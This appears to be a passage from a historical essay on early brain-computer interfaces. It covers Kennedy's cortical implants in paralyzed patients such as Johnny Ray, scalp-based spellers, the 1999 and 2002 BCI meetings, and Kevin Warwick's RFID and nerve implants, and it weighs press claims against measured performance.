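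Scalp recordings already allowed some paralyzed people to spell, so Kennedy had to justify surgery. In *Direct Control of a Computer from the Human Central Nervous System* (2000), he, Bakay and three colleagues argued that recording directly from the cortex should be faster and more precise than scalp recording could be, even in theory.

Few people were willing to fund research on brain implants for paralyzed patients. *Turning Thoughts Into Action* (Brown, 1999), a Washington Post report, recounts that Kennedy finished his monkey experiments in 1992, nearly went broke, and retrained as a neurologist. He then paid for the research out of his medical practice and worked on it for a day and a half each week. The US National Institutes of Health were spending about $900,000 a year on such devices, out of a budget of $15 billion.

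### The first patient

The Food and Drug Administration allowed Kennedy and Bakay to try the device in three people. The first was a woman in the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. In 1996 she received two electrodes in the hand area of her right motor cortex, which controls movement on the left side of the body.

Kübler, Kotchoubey and colleagues (2001), in *Brain-Computer Communication*, report that the electrodes picked up spikes from day 16. The woman practised raising and lowering the firing rate to produce a two-state signal, with feedback from a screen and a loudspeaker. She died of her illness 76 days after the operation.

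Accounts of what she achieved differ. Mokienko writes that she learned to move a cursor up and down almost as soon as the signal was stable. Kübler and colleagues write that she died before she could use the device to communicate, and Brown writes that she did not have time to learn to do anything with her signals. These accounts are compatible if the cursor only displayed her firing rate. If her signal took at least six weeks to settle, as was usual, it was stable for about a month before she died.

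Even so, her case showed that a person who had lost almost all movement could still deliberately change the firing of neurons in her motor cortex, which experiments on healthy animals could not show. If paralysis had silenced those neurons or put them beyond her control, the approach would have failed.

### Johnny Ray

The second patient was Johnny Ray, a drywall contractor and amateur guitarist from Carrollton, Georgia. In late 1997 a blood vessel burst in his brainstem, which carries the signals between the brain and the body. The stroke left him locked-in, on a ventilator, and able to move little except his eyes, tongue and face. He answered questions by blinking. In the spring of 1998 Bakay placed two electrodes side by side in Ray's brain, where a scan had shown activity when Ray thought about moving his left hand.

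Brown watched Ray practise on day 259. By then one implanted electrode worked too poorly to use, and the other could move the cursor only to the right. Ray had recovered slight movement in one toe and one thumb, so Kennedy taped electrodes to the skin there to pick up the muscle signals. Ray used his toe to move the cursor down and his thumb to click.

The screen showed a keyboard, and the task was to spell "John". Ray first landed on H, next to the J he wanted. On his next try he overshot the J, sent the cursor off the edge of the screen and round again, and clicked on M, one row too low. Many minutes later he had typed "MJOJ]". He started again and spelled the name without an error in about six minutes, and rated the effort five out of five.

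Four letters in six minutes is about 0.7 letters a minute. Muscles controlled two of the three functions, so only the movement to the right counts under the definition of a BCI. The result is weaker evidence of control by brain signals than describing the man as typing with his thoughts would suggest.

Ray did get faster, and Kübler and colleagues give his best rate as three letters in 60 seconds, on day 423. Mokienko writes that once Ray's signal was stable, he needed six months of practice before he could type, and that he later moved the cursor in several directions and controlled the fingers of a simulated hand.

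He also used icons that stood for whole messages. An Atlanta Braves cap produced an introduction with his name, and a blue ice cube produced "I feel too cold," a sentence that would have taken about five minutes to spell at his best speed. But with the icons he could say only what someone had prepared for him.

Tiredness was a constant problem because it weakened Ray's signals, which grew stronger when he joked with the team. A programmer, Melody Moore, therefore rewrote the software to adjust the effort needed to move the cursor. Pressure sores, infection and painkillers then stopped him practising for several weeks. His stepson thought Ray had expected the computer to be much quicker.

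### The thoughts that moved the cursor

Ray at first controlled the cursor by imagining that he was moving his left hand. By day 259, the working electrode responded when he thought about moving part of his face, a change nobody had planned. Kennedy's team believed that his brain had reorganized, giving more of the motor cortex to the muscles he could still use.

Moore and Kennedy (2000) report in *Human Factors Issues in the Neural Signals Direct Brain-Computer Interface* that the control later moved to Ray's neck and an eyebrow, and that eventually he was not aware of moving or imagining any part of his body. When the team asked what he was thinking of to move the cursor, he spelled "NOTHING". They called the area around the electrode "cursor cortex" and suggested that it had become dedicated to the new task.

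The answer is plausible, since a person who learns to ride a bicycle also stops thinking about each movement. But it does not prove that a patch of cortex had taken on a new function. Ray could still move his face, and might have been tensing a muscle without noticing. Wolpaw and colleagues also warned, in their report on the field's first meeting, that people who use BCIs give unreliable accounts of how they do it. To settle the question, the team would have had to record Ray's facial muscles and his neurons together and find that the cursor moved while the muscles stayed still.

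The third patient, a 40-year-old man with a progressive muscle disease, received his implant in 1999. He learned to move the cursor in one direction, but his illness then damaged his ability to think. In *Computer control using human intracortical local field potentials* (2004), Kennedy's group described two patients working with a virtual keyboard and a simulated finger. By then the group was basing control on local field potentials, the combined activity of many cells near the electrode.

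### How the press described the results

Popular accounts made the work sound further along than it was. The press release that Yudkowsky forwarded in October 1998 described two patients who could move a cursor, but one of them had died at least a year and a half earlier and had never communicated with the device. Discover's *Mind Over Matter* describes a patient who stops the cursor on an icon or letter by concentrating or relaxing, and a computer that then speaks or prints the message. The device was designed to work this way, but two months after the press release Ray still needed his toe and thumb.

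GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that claims the invention, writes that Ray "mastered the keyboard" and held short conversations with his doctors. It also says he had been almost completely paralyzed for six years. But Brown, who met him, dates the stroke to about 14 months before January 1999, and Mokienko puts the operation three months after the stroke. The shorter period is almost certainly right. The difference matters because neurons might respond differently after six years without movement than after a few months.

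Bakay told reporters, "If you can run a computer, you can talk to the world." Ray typed three letters a minute, so a sentence of that length would have taken him about 17 minutes.

Brown was more careful, and wondered whether Kennedy would turn out to be another Alexander Graham Bell or another Johann Philipp Reis, who built a telephone from a violin case and sausage skin 16 years before Bell, but one that didn't work well enough to use. The comparison with Reis has held up better. Kennedy proved that a paralyzed person could operate a computer through electrodes in the cortex, but the BrainGate trials, which began in 2004, used the Utah array of silicon needles instead of his electrode.

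The cone did last. *Histological Confirmation of Myelinated Neural Filaments* reports nerve fibres inside one that had been implanted in a later patient for 13 years.

### Spelling without surgery

Kennedy's expectation that implants would be faster can be tested against the scalp systems of the same years. Niels Birbaumer's group in Tübingen, Germany, published a spelling device for paralyzed people in 1999. It used slow cortical potentials, shifts in the brain's voltage that last from half a second to ten seconds. In their 2002 review, Wolpaw and colleagues describe how a person spells with it:

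1. The computer offers half of the alphabet. For two seconds it measures the voltage at the top of the scalp as a baseline.
2. For the next two seconds the user raises or lowers the voltage, which moves a cursor up or down the screen. One direction accepts the letters and the other rejects them.
3. If the user rejects the first half, the computer offers the second. Once the user accepts a half, the computer splits it in two and offers a quarter of the alphabet, and so on until one letter remains.
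4. An option to go back allows the user to undo a mistake.

Users trained for weeks or months, in several one- to two-hour sessions a week, and moved on to spelling once they were right about 75% of the time. Birbaumer's group tested the device extensively in people with late-stage ALS. Those who chose correctly 65% to 90% of the time could write 0.15 to 3 letters a minute.

The top figure is close to the design's maximum. Halving an alphabet down to a single letter takes about five steps. At four seconds a step, that is 20 seconds a letter, or three letters a minute. This leaves no time to reject a set of letters or correct a mistake, unless the program makes common letters reachable in fewer steps.

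Errors slow writing far more than the information transfer rate suggests. For two choices, the formula gives 0.53 bits per selection at 90% accuracy and 0.07 bits at 65%, a factor of about eight. The reported writing speeds differ by a factor of 20, which is more than the formula predicts because it leaves out the time spent correcting mistakes.

Patients valued the device even though it was slow. Word prediction from the first two letters made it considerably faster, and one user could browse the Internet. People who kept the electrodes glued on could start the system at any hour by producing a set pattern of voltages, which may matter more than typing speed to someone who wants a nurse at night.

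Detecting the brain's response to flashing letters was potentially faster. Kübler and colleagues cite a prediction of 7.8 characters a minute at 80% accuracy with a 36-cell grid. The formula gives 3.4 bits per selection, or about 27 bits a minute. Perfect accuracy would have taken a minute per character, which the method's developers considered unacceptably slow. Most of the people the developers tested were healthy, and the four with disabilities were wheelchair users from a university who were not locked-in.

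| System | What carried the signal | Letters a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny Ray, day 259 | One electrode in the cortex, plus toe and thumb muscles | 0.7 |
| Johnny Ray, day 423 | Electrode in the cortex | 3 at best |
| Birbaumer's speller | Slow voltage shifts at the scalp | 0.15–3 |
| Flashing letters, 80% accurate | Scalp response to the chosen letter | 7.8 (predicted) |
| Sutter's system | Brain response to the symbol the user looks at | 50–60 |

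Ray therefore communicated no faster with his implant than a good user of Birbaumer's scalp electrodes could. This did not disprove Kennedy's theoretical argument, since a single working electrode hardly tests it. But a patient deciding in 2000 whether to have brain surgery would have found no evidence that it led to faster communication.

The fastest system in the table came from Erich Sutter, who had described it by 1992. Its user looks at one of 64 flickering symbols, and the computer identifies the symbol from activity in the visual cortex. Healthy volunteers wrote 10 to 12 words a minute. A man with ALS, whose muscle twitches spoiled the scalp signal, had a strip of four electrodes implanted between his skull and the membrane around his brain. He reached the same speed and used the system at home.

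Wolpaw and colleagues put this system in a separate class because it depends on the muscles that move the eyes. The distinction matters for people who have lost control of even those muscles. Ray could still move his eyes, and a device that followed his gaze might have let him write much faster than his implant did.

Well before Ray, Sutter's patient also operated a computer with an implant that recorded brain activity, though the implant lay outside the brain. An even earlier experiment used electrodes inside the brain. Mokienko recounts that in 1963 the British researcher Grey Walter is thought to have connected a slide projector to electrodes that some patients already had in their motor cortex for medical reasons. The patients pressed a button to change the slide, unaware that the button did nothing and that their brain signals controlled the projector. They were surprised when the slides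 changed before they pressed the button.

### Recording from more neurons in animals

Other researchers thought a useful implant would need many more neurons than Kennedy's electrodes could reach. In 1999 John Chapin, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever that moved a robot arm, which brought them water. They used a computer to predict the lever's movement from the activity of neurons in the rats' brains. The researchers then disconnected the lever and used the neurons' activity to control the arm. Four of the six rats continued to get water this way. In those four, the electrodes had picked up more than 25 neurons related to the task. With practice the rats pressed the lever less, and some stopped altogether.

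In 2000 Johan Wessberg, Nicolelis and colleagues moved from rats to monkeys and from one dimension of movement to three. Maguire summarizes the design in *The Plug to the Brain* (2001). The team implanted up to 96 wires, each 50 micrometres thick, in several areas of the cortex. As a monkey moved its hand, a computer predicted the hand's path from the neurons' activity and sent it to two robot arms, one in the laboratory and one connected over the Internet. The remote arm was 950 kilometres away, according to MIT Technology Review's *Implanting Hope* (2005).

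The scientific advance was predicting the path of the monkey's hand through space from the activity of just a few dozen neurons. The robot's distance attracted attention, but once a computer has turned brain activity into coordinates, it can send them anywhere. The monkey was still moving its own hand and had no feedback from the robot, so it could not learn to correct the robot's errors.

Andrew Schwartz's group published more detailed figures for a similar system in *Work Toward Real-Time Control of a Cortical Neural Prothesis* (Isaacs, Weber and Schwartz, 2000). The group recorded more than 30 neurons at once while monkeys reached for one of eight targets. Every 20 milliseconds the computer compared the latest activity with examples from training and assigned the hand velocity that had accompanied the closest match. It then added up these velocities to produce a path. Over two months the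 path ended nearest the correct target in 1,398 of 2,040 reaches, or 68.5%, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. On the best day the figure was 87.5%.

The formula for eight choices gives about 1.2 bits per reach at 68.5% accuracy. If a person could make one such choice every second, they would convey 73 bits a minute, nearly three times as many as with the best BCIs of 1999. This helps show why the researchers working with animals were hopeful even though Ray was slow.

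However, the computer learned by matching neural activity to recordings of the monkey's hand movements, and a paralyzed person cannot make such movements. Kennedy's patients had shown that a paralyzed person could still control a few neurons. Only a human trial could show whether dozens of neurons would still fire in the patterns of normal movement years after an injury.

### The first international meeting, June 1999

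A 1999 meeting near Albany brought together 50 scientists and engineers from 22 research groups in six countries. They put the top speed of existing BCIs at 5 to 25 bits a minute.

The researchers had reason to expect slow progress. In the early 1970s, the US Defense Department's research agency funded work on using brain signals to help military personnel perform better under heavy mental load. Wolpaw and colleagues write that the work yielded some insights but made minimal progress towards its goals. It aimed to enhance healthy people two decades before the Extropians discussed the idea. The work's most successful successor was Jacques Vidal's laboratory in Los Angeles, where people steered a cursor through a maze using their brain responses to visual patterns.

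Participants in the session on implants disagreed about how many neurons a patient needed. Some expected one or two to provide useful information from a person who was otherwise locked-in. Others believed it would take at least 50 to 100 to communicate fast enough to justify surgery. Ray's results fit both positions, since one working electrode let him write, but no faster than people without implants.

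Participants rejected the idea of tapping into the brain like a telephone line, and Ray's changing control of the cursor also contradicts it. If the electrode had only been intercepting a fixed command to his left hand, the signal should have disappeared when the neurons around it took on other functions. Instead, he learned a skill and kept it as the neurons' connection to his body changed. Participants in the implant session improved the analogy by comparing a recording from a paralyzed person to a tap on a conversation "in which one party has hung up". Because the body no longer responds, the device has to supply the feedback that movement used to provide.

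If using a BCI is a skill, forecasts need to allow time for users to practise and for researchers to learn how to teach them. Faster computers and more electrodes can remove only part of the delay. Kübler and colleagues went further and argued that psychology was holding the field back more than technology was. They pointed out that engineers had developed many methods for analysing brain signals, but few patients used one in daily life.

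Progress also depended on resources. The participants complained that few people worked in the field and that funding was modest. Companies would take an interest only if the devices could help many more people than the small number who are locked-in. Part of the expected slowness may have reflected the budgets of 1999 rather than the difficulty of the problem.

The researchers warned that "naive and overly enthusiastic media attention" would probably do harm in the long run. Wolpaw and colleagues argued in 2002 that this was because exaggerated reports raise the public's hopes and make other scientists sceptical. Participants in the implant session also worried that people with severe disabilities who volunteer for an operation may greatly overestimate what it can do for them. Ray, by his stepson's account, had expected something faster.

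### The distance to Vinge's figures

The 1999 rates allow a direct comparison with the predictions. Vinge had written that 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a link through the optic nerve had the potential for about 1 million. The best BCIs compare with these figures as follows:

- 25 bits per minute ÷ 60 ≈ 0.42 bits per second
- 100 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 240
- 1,000,000 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.4 million

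At the bottom of the range, 5 bits a minute, the gaps are five times as large: 1,200 and 12 million.

The comparison with 100 bits per second is fair, since Vinge was thinking of patients such as Ray who wanted to communicate. The comparison with the optic nerve is looser, because the optic nerve carries signals into the brain and Ray's implant carried them out.

Kurzweil was not troubled by these large gaps because exponential growth can close them. A factor of 240 is about eight doublings, and a factor of 2.4 million is about 21. To go from 25 bits a minute in 1999 to 1 million bits per second in 2029, as Kurzweil forecast, rates would have had to double every 17 months or so. Computer chips had improved at roughly that pace for decades, but it was unclear whether brain links would improve as quickly or only as fast as the surgery and training they required.

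### The second meeting, June 2002

Between the field's first and second meetings, both held at the same place, the number of groups rose from 22 to 38 and the number of participants from 50 to 92. *A Review of the Second International Meeting* (Vaughan et al., 2003) still gave the maximum rate as 25 bits a minute. If the rate had doubled every 17 months, it would have reached about 108 bits a minute by the second meeting.

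Three years is a short time, and the figure is a rounded summary, so it might not show slow improvements. It also covers only systems that people used, not what researchers were learning from monkeys. But it contradicts the idea that rates were already rising along with computing power, which grew a great deal in that time.

The organizers chose "Moving Beyond Demonstrations" as the meeting's theme. Researchers had shown many times that a person could move a cursor or choose a letter, and the organizers now wanted methodical studies of whether the devices were useful. Such studies proved hard even to plan. One panel proposed comparing brain signals on three tasks: operating a television, spelling, and controlling a robot arm. The participants could not agree on whether these were the right tasks or what counted as good performance.

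The panel debated whether spikes or the combined signals of many cells made the better control signal. Implants provided a much stronger signal, but the panel noted that people might be reluctant to accept a brain implant for research when nobody could guarantee that it would let them control or communicate anything.

### More hopeful forecasts

Nicolelis expected more from the animal experiments than the participants in the two meetings did. In a statement that Maguire quoted in December 2001, he called the Internet experiment modest, but he thought that if the robot arm sent back images, forces or textures, the brain might come to treat it as part of the body. This was a hypothesis about plasticity, and he gave no date or data rate. He saw how far the effect could go as the main open question. Ray's experience offers the hypothesis some support, since he learned to steer a cursor without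 thinking of his own limbs. But controlling a device as if it were a limb would not give a person new knowledge or faster reasoning.

Maguire expected wearable computers in the early 21st century and implants in 20 to 30 years, between 2021 and 2031, for work and play as well as medical use. The implants might let people interact with computers at least ten times faster. An expert typist conveys about 10 bits per second, so a tenfold increase would mean 100 bits per second, the rate Vinge had called low. Maguire's slides include no basis for the factor of ten.

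Scientific American reported that Kennedy believed Erik Ramsey, a locked-in man who had received one of Kennedy's electrodes in 2004, would recover his full range of speech by 2010. The best result that Mokienko lists for Ramsey is 70% accuracy on vowels.

In 2005 the head of Cyberkinetics, the company behind the BrainGate implant, hoped to sell it within five years. It was still experimental in 2026, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), although R&D World reports that one user typed 110 characters a minute with it, 37 times Ray's best. Also in 2005, Schwartz aimed to have a robot arm working well in people within about five years. Mokienko dates the first published study of a patient controlling an arm with seven independent movements to 2013, about three years after Schwartz's target.

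These are only a few forecasts, and reporters may have picked the bolder ones. Still, the researchers who expected gradual improvement came closer than those who named a year for a finished treatment. Schwartz had already built such an arm and seen it work for monkeys, and he predicted that it would work for people too. Kennedy predicted that a few neurons would yield all the sounds of speech, which nobody had achieved in any animal or person.

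Nicolelis and Schwartz, both competitors of the BrainGate team, criticized its first trial. According to MIT Technology Review, Nicolelis dismissed it as a "stunt" that skipped necessary steps, and Schwartz doubted that it would improve the life of anyone who could still talk or blink. Although he was a competitor, Schwartz was applying the test set at the 1999 meeting, that an implant must offer a substantial advantage over simpler aids.

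Kennedy later took up the futurists' larger hope. Kennedy (2014) argued in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the "moment of singularity"* that people with implants might gain total memory, unlimited calculation and instant communication, and so delay or prevent the moment when AI surpasses them. He assumed that recording and stimulating electrodes would keep improving until engineers could connect the whole brain.

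He admitted that he did not know how a brain would take in so much information without being overwhelmed, or whether it should arrive in the visual cortex, the hippocampus (a structure needed for forming memories) or somewhere else. He thought it more likely that the knowledge would stay in outside computers and that people would look things up, perhaps much as they use a search engine. An implant used this way would have to pass Sandberg's test of being a lot better than a smartphone.

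## Kevin Warwick's implants of 1998 and 2002

In August 1998, two months before the news of Johnny Ray's implant, newspapers reported that Kevin Warwick, a British professor who headed the cybernetics department at the University of Reading, had become part machine. He had a chip in his arm that opened doors as he walked around the building, but it had no connection to his nervous system. Unlike Kennedy's patients, he was healthy and was experimenting on himself. In 2002 he received a second implant, which connected a nerve in his arm to a computer and has a much better claim to be serious research.

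### How the 1998 chip opened doors

On Monday 24 August 1998, Warwick's doctor placed a glass capsule in the upper part of his left arm, under the skin and on top of the muscle. The Independent's *Professor has world's first silicon chip implant* gives its size as 23 by 3 millimetres. Radford (1998), in *Cyborg scientist opens a door to the future*, describes a magnetic coil and a 64-bit chip inside. They worked as follows:

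1. An antenna in the building sent out radio waves.
2. As Warwick's arm passed through them, the waves produced a current in the coil, which powered the chip.
3. The chip transmitted an identifying signal, which was the same every time.
4. Another part of the antenna network picked up the signal and passed it to a computer, which matched it to Warwick.
5. The computer opened the door, switched on the lights or played a recorded greeting, depending on where he was.

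None of these steps involved a nerve. The capsule had no electrodes, and it would have sent the same signal if Warwick had been asleep. He could choose which door to approach, but he did so by walking. Because the capsule could send only one message, N = 1 in the formula for the information transfer rate, and log₂ 1 is 0 bits.

*Microchip Under His Skin*, published in The Christian Science Monitor within two weeks of the operation, pointed out that a card in Warwick's pocket would have worked just as well. Warwick later demonstrated this himself by mounting the capsule on a piece of card, after his doctor had removed it on the ninth day. In *The latest in silicon implants*, the journalist Harriet Swain (1998) describes touring the department with him that winter. As he carried the card, doors still opened, lights came on and a voice said "Hello Kevin."

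Warwick noted at the time that an implant is harder to lose or steal than a card, and suggested that implants might replace credit cards. He had to weigh this advantage against the risks of surgery, infection and broken glass. According to Swain, a chip exploded during one attempt to sterilize it in boiling water, so Warwick heated the implant in an oven and took antibiotics.

### What Warwick said and what the press reported

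Warwick announced the implant at a news conference the day after the operation. *Professor claims to receive first chip implant*, a Reuters report by Winton, quotes him calling it a research experiment on communication between a computer and himself. Warwick suggested that such chips could control access to guns or track employees, and he worried about buildings telling people what to do. These uses were realistic because they only require a machine to identify a person.

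He also said it was appropriate for a professor of cybernetics to become "a true Cyborg", part man and part machine. He told The Independent that people with silicon implants could stay ahead of intelligent machines. The chip in his arm did not support this claim, since it did not improve his memory, knowledge or speed of thought.

Some of the confusion came from Warwick. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he recalled growing close to the computer and said, "When you are linking your brain up like that, you change who you are." The article itself reported that he planned to wire his brain directly to his computer, but later described the planned device as a collar around the nerves in his arm. IT World Canada's *Implanted technology keeps bionic man connected* reported that the first chip had let computer signals travel in and out of his body. This was true of radio waves, but many readers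 would have taken it to mean more than that.

The most interesting thing Warwick reported was feeling close to the computer. He compared himself and the computer to Siamese twins, and said that losing the implant felt like losing a friend. He told Swain that the feeling had gone, even though the same chip, now on a card, still opened doors for him. The implant may have felt different from a card, but this is one man's impression, and he had expected the experiment to matter. He could have tested this by asking other people to carry either a card or an implant for nine days and comparing what they felt.

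In *Cyborg 1.0*, a cover story for Wired, Warwick (2000) defended the trial on narrower grounds. He wrote that its aim was to find out whether information could travel to and from an implant, and that it had succeeded. This is a fair description of what the implant sent, which was an identifying signal to the building, but what it received was mainly power, along with the cue to reply. The trial also showed that fixed antennas could detect an implanted tag as its owner walked by, but this is a result about radio tags, which skeptics of joining brains to computers had not disputed.

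### The question of who was first

Many people already had implanted chips when the university stated that Warwick's 1998 implant was the first a surgeon had ever put into a human being. Peter Cochrane, head of research at British Telecom, told IT World Canada that more than a million people were living with chips in pacemakers and other medical devices. Thousands more had cochlear implants, and Kennedy's first patient had received her electrodes and transmitter in 1996.

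On 11 November 1997, nine months before Warwick's operation, the artist Eduardo Kac put an identification chip in his own ankle at a cultural centre in São Paulo, as part of a work called *Time Capsule*. Machado (1998), in *A MICROCHIP INSIDE THE BODY*, describes a tag of the kind used to recover lost pets, with a chip, a coil and a capacitor sealed in glass. It transmitted a nine-digit number when a portable scanner energized it. Kac then registered himself in an American database over the Internet. Technology and Society's *A Brief Overview of Non-Medical Implants between 1997-2013 (Part 1)* names him as the first person to implant himself with a non-medical device.

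The evidence for Kac's priority was written down five days after the event. In *Invasive interface*, a message to a mailing list on wearable computers, Paulos (1997) said that Kac had implanted a "dumb" chip, which could only transmit an identification number. Warwick's chip had the same limitation.

Kac's chip did not open doors, so Warwick may well have been the first person whose implant operated systems in a building. Years later he was still making the broader claim, telling Digital Trends, a technology website, that nobody at the time had tried an implant. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* more accurately calls him one of the first people to have an implanted radio tag.

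Whether Warwick was the first cyborg depends on the definition. In the BBC column *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg*, Green (2002) objected that the word normally includes people with pacemakers and cochlear implants. Warwick answered that those devices repair a defect, whereas he was adding new abilities. By that standard, the 1998 chip is a poor candidate because a card could provide the ability it added. In an interview for Live Science's *Who was the first cyborg?*, Warwick himself attributed his status as the first cyborg to his 2002 implant.

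### The critics and Warwick's defenders

Critics objected to Warwick's publicity more than to the chip. In *Cyber-humans*, a generally friendly notice in a cybernetics journal, Rudall (1999) conceded that the chip would have worked anywhere on Warwick's person, but valued it for drawing attention to such systems. The Register, a British technology news site that had questioned Warwick's claims since November 1999, attacked that attention in *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001). It complained that the BBC, CNN and The Times had taken him at his word, and quoted Blay Whitby of Sussex University, who compared him to the people who strapped on feathered wings and jumped off towers, contributing nothing to the science of flight.

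The dispute became public in December 2000, when the Royal Institution in London chose Warwick to give its Christmas lectures for children. Writing on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest society for AI research, Colton (2000) argued in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have had the same effect as the implant, and that the stunt trivialized important technology such as pacemakers. The committee also worried that the lectures would lend authority to Warwick's predictions about robots taking over, which it said most AI researchers did not share.

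Times Higher Education reported that the Royal Institution received 28 complaints, some of them remarkably alike. The institution's director of operations called Warwick a respected academic and a good communicator, and said that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". Warwick replied that the lectures were meant to excite children about science. Neither reply addressed Colton's point about the badge. Warwick told The Guardian that his critics in the media were probably jealous, and that they would not matter if his work could help a blind person get around. The 1998 chip could not do that, but he was already preparing an implant that might.

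### Plans for a second implant

In his Wired article, Warwick wrote that he planned to record the nerve signals that accompany a movement, play them back to his arm and see whether the movement recurred. He wanted to do the same with pain, happiness and the effects of a glass or two of wine, and then to exchange signals with his wife, Irena. He speculated that electronic signals might one day replace drugs and even cure cancer.

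Movement commands and pain signals travel through the nerves of the arm, so it made sense to look for them there, but happiness does not travel through those nerves. An emotion can make the palms sweat, which leaves a trace in the nerves, but replaying that trace would at most make the palms sweat again. Green suggested that Warwick start by studying why he believed that moods depend on the arm's motor neurons.

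Warwick compared the method to listening in on a telephone line. Wolpaw and colleagues had rejected this analogy for the brain, but it suits a nerve in the arm better. By the time a command reaches the arm, the brain has worked out which muscles to move, and each fibre leads to a particular muscle or comes from a particular patch of skin.

### A hundred electrodes in the median nerve

On 14 March 2002, surgeons in Oxford fired an array of 100 silicon electrodes into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, just below the wrist. The nerve carries feeling from the thumb and nearest fingers, and commands to some hand muscles. Digital Trends identifies the array as a BrainGate, the device later implanted in the brains of paralyzed people. Warwick kept it for 96 days.

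*The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) describes 22 wires that ran under the skin from the array to a point below the elbow, where they came out and joined a circuit board. So at most 22 of the array's 100 electrodes can have been in use.

Publicity again came before results. In Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002), Warwick describes a Friday of live broadcasts to Britain and North America, after which so many people visited his website that it crashed. The following Wednesday, his team connected the implant to a computer for the first time to see whether it would pick up a useful signal. CNN's *cyborg in oxford* (2002) had reported on the day of the broadcasts that the surgery effectively made him the world's first cyborg. The project had cost more than £500,000, and he depended on sponsors for the money.

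*The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) describes three demonstrations that the signals were usable. In the most informative one, Warwick controlled a robotic hand while blindfolded. When he closed his own hand, the electrodes picked up the activity in the nerve and a computer translated it into a command to grip. Sensors on the robotic hand measured the force of the grip and detected whether the object was slipping. The computer sent this information back as pulses of current in the nerve, which came faster as the grip tightened. Warwick learned to use the pulses to hold an object with suitable force.

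The team repeated the demonstration over the Internet, with Warwick in New York and the robotic hand in Reading. As in Nicolelis's experiment with monkeys two years earlier, the distance made little scientific difference. Unlike the monkeys, Warwick could feel what the robotic hand was doing and adjust.

In the third demonstration, Warwick steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand. The controller cycled through the possible actions, and a signal from the nerve stopped it at the one he wanted. This let him select several commands with a very simple signal, but he had to wait for the controller to reach the right one.

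Warwick also experimented with ultrasonic sensing. Live Science describes a baseball cap with ultrasonic sensors that sent pulses to his nerve more rapidly as objects approached, letting him judge how close things were without looking. The information was new to him, but it arrived through nerve fibres that normally carry feeling from the hand, so he was interpreting a code of touches, much as Maguire had hoped people would learn a visual code. A small vibrating motor on the skin could have delivered the same pulses without surgery. The cap did not show that the brain can accept a truly additional channel, which Vinge had thought would be very difficult.

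### What the experiment showed about nerves

Gasson, Hutt and colleagues (2005) state in *Invasive neural prosthesis for neural signal detection and nerve stimulation* that nobody had used such a device in a healthy person before. They found no infection, no loss of feeling or movement that Warwick could notice, and no measurable lasting harm. Nerves had tolerated penetrating electrodes in animals, and this was useful evidence that they could in humans too, though it came from only one person.

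Warwick's surgeons removed the implant because the connection through his skin was wearing out. Cochlear implants and Kennedy's electrodes avoid this problem by using coils to send power and signals through intact skin.

Warwick's responses to stimulation improved considerably over the three months, and his team suggested that he was learning to process the signals. This is consistent with the experience of people with cochlear implants. Because Warwick was both the only subject and the lead researcher, his results are weak evidence of how much other people would improve, but the blindfold ensured that he was not relying on sight.

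Even before the tests began, specialists doubted they would lead anywhere. New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) quotes Nick Donaldson, a medical engineer at University College London, who thought the experiment was good for the entertainment industry but would contribute nothing to neuroscience. Inman Harvey of Sussex University told Selim and Drinkell that Warwick was a "buffoon" who believed his own ridiculous predictions. Kennedy defended him in the same article. He accepted that others were doing more to advance the technology and that Warwick courted attention, but thought any observation was important in such a new field, especially one on a human.

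Kennedy's defence is convincing for the published results, which are modest and specific. Donaldson had better grounds for doubting the main medical purpose that Warwick's team put forward, helping people with spinal injuries. A severe injury to the spinal cord in the neck can stop the brain's commands from reaching the arm. An array in the arm would then have no commands to record, although it might still stimulate muscles. The person's intentions would have to be detected above the injury, usually in the brain.

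The results were more relevant to amputees, whose remaining nerves are still connected to the brain, but Warwick's case differed from theirs. The muscles that close the fingers are mostly in the forearm, and their nerve branches leave the median nerve above the wrist. When he made a fist, his electrodes therefore probably picked up a good deal of sensation from his moving hand as well as commands to it. An amputee has no hand to produce those sensations. Wendelken (2017) later showed that Warwick's general approach worked for amputees, using arrays with many more channels in their arm nerves. Over four to five weeks, the amputees controlled several movements of a virtual hand and felt a wide range of sensations across the hand they had lost.

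### The link with Irena Warwick

Irena Warwick took part for a single afternoon, with three wires coming out of her arm just above the wrist. According to Selim and Drinkell, when she moved a finger or made a fist, an electrode picked up the activity in her nerve. A computer decoded it and sent a signal over the Internet to a second computer, which passed it by radio to the equipment on her husband Kevin's arm. The equipment stimulated his nerve, and he felt a tingling like a mild electric shock. In *Professor to wire computer chip into his nervous system*, posted to the Extropian list before the operation, Finney (2000) had predicted that Kevin would feel a tingling at most.

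If Warwick's wife moved her hand three times, he felt three pulses. If she could make or withhold one movement each second, the link would carry at most 1 bit per second, compared with about 13 for speech by Zheng and Meister's estimate. Green called it a primitive kind of Morse code, far from the emotions and sexual arousal that Warwick had talked about transmitting.

In an interview quoted in Defense One's *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (2014), Warwick described it much more grandly, as the first purely electronic communication from brain to brain. Ruffini, a researcher also quoted in the article, disagreed because the signal passed through the nerves of the arm, with the hand as an intermediary. Irena Warwick had to move her hand to send a message and her husband had to feel something in his arm to receive it, so their brains were involved as they would be if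 one had tapped the other on the shoulder.

The team's own paper was more careful than the interview. In *Thought communication and control*, Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004) describe a connection between two nervous systems as a first step and write that communication by thought would require implants in the central nervous system. The University of Southampton made the same distinction when it announced its own brain-to-brain experiment. It credited Warwick with a link between people's nervous systems but claimed the first true link between brains for its own researcher.

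John Chapin, who had trained rats to control a robot arm with their neurons, doubted that the next step was possible. He told Selim and Drinkell that simple movements are localized in the motor cortex, whereas abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout the brain. Warwick replied that stimulating certain areas can produce fear or anger, and that it was not much of a stretch to imagine recording such signals and playing them back. It is a larger stretch than he suggested, because recording one person's fear and recreating it in another requires understanding the pattern of activity behind that particular fear, which triggering fear with an electrode does not.

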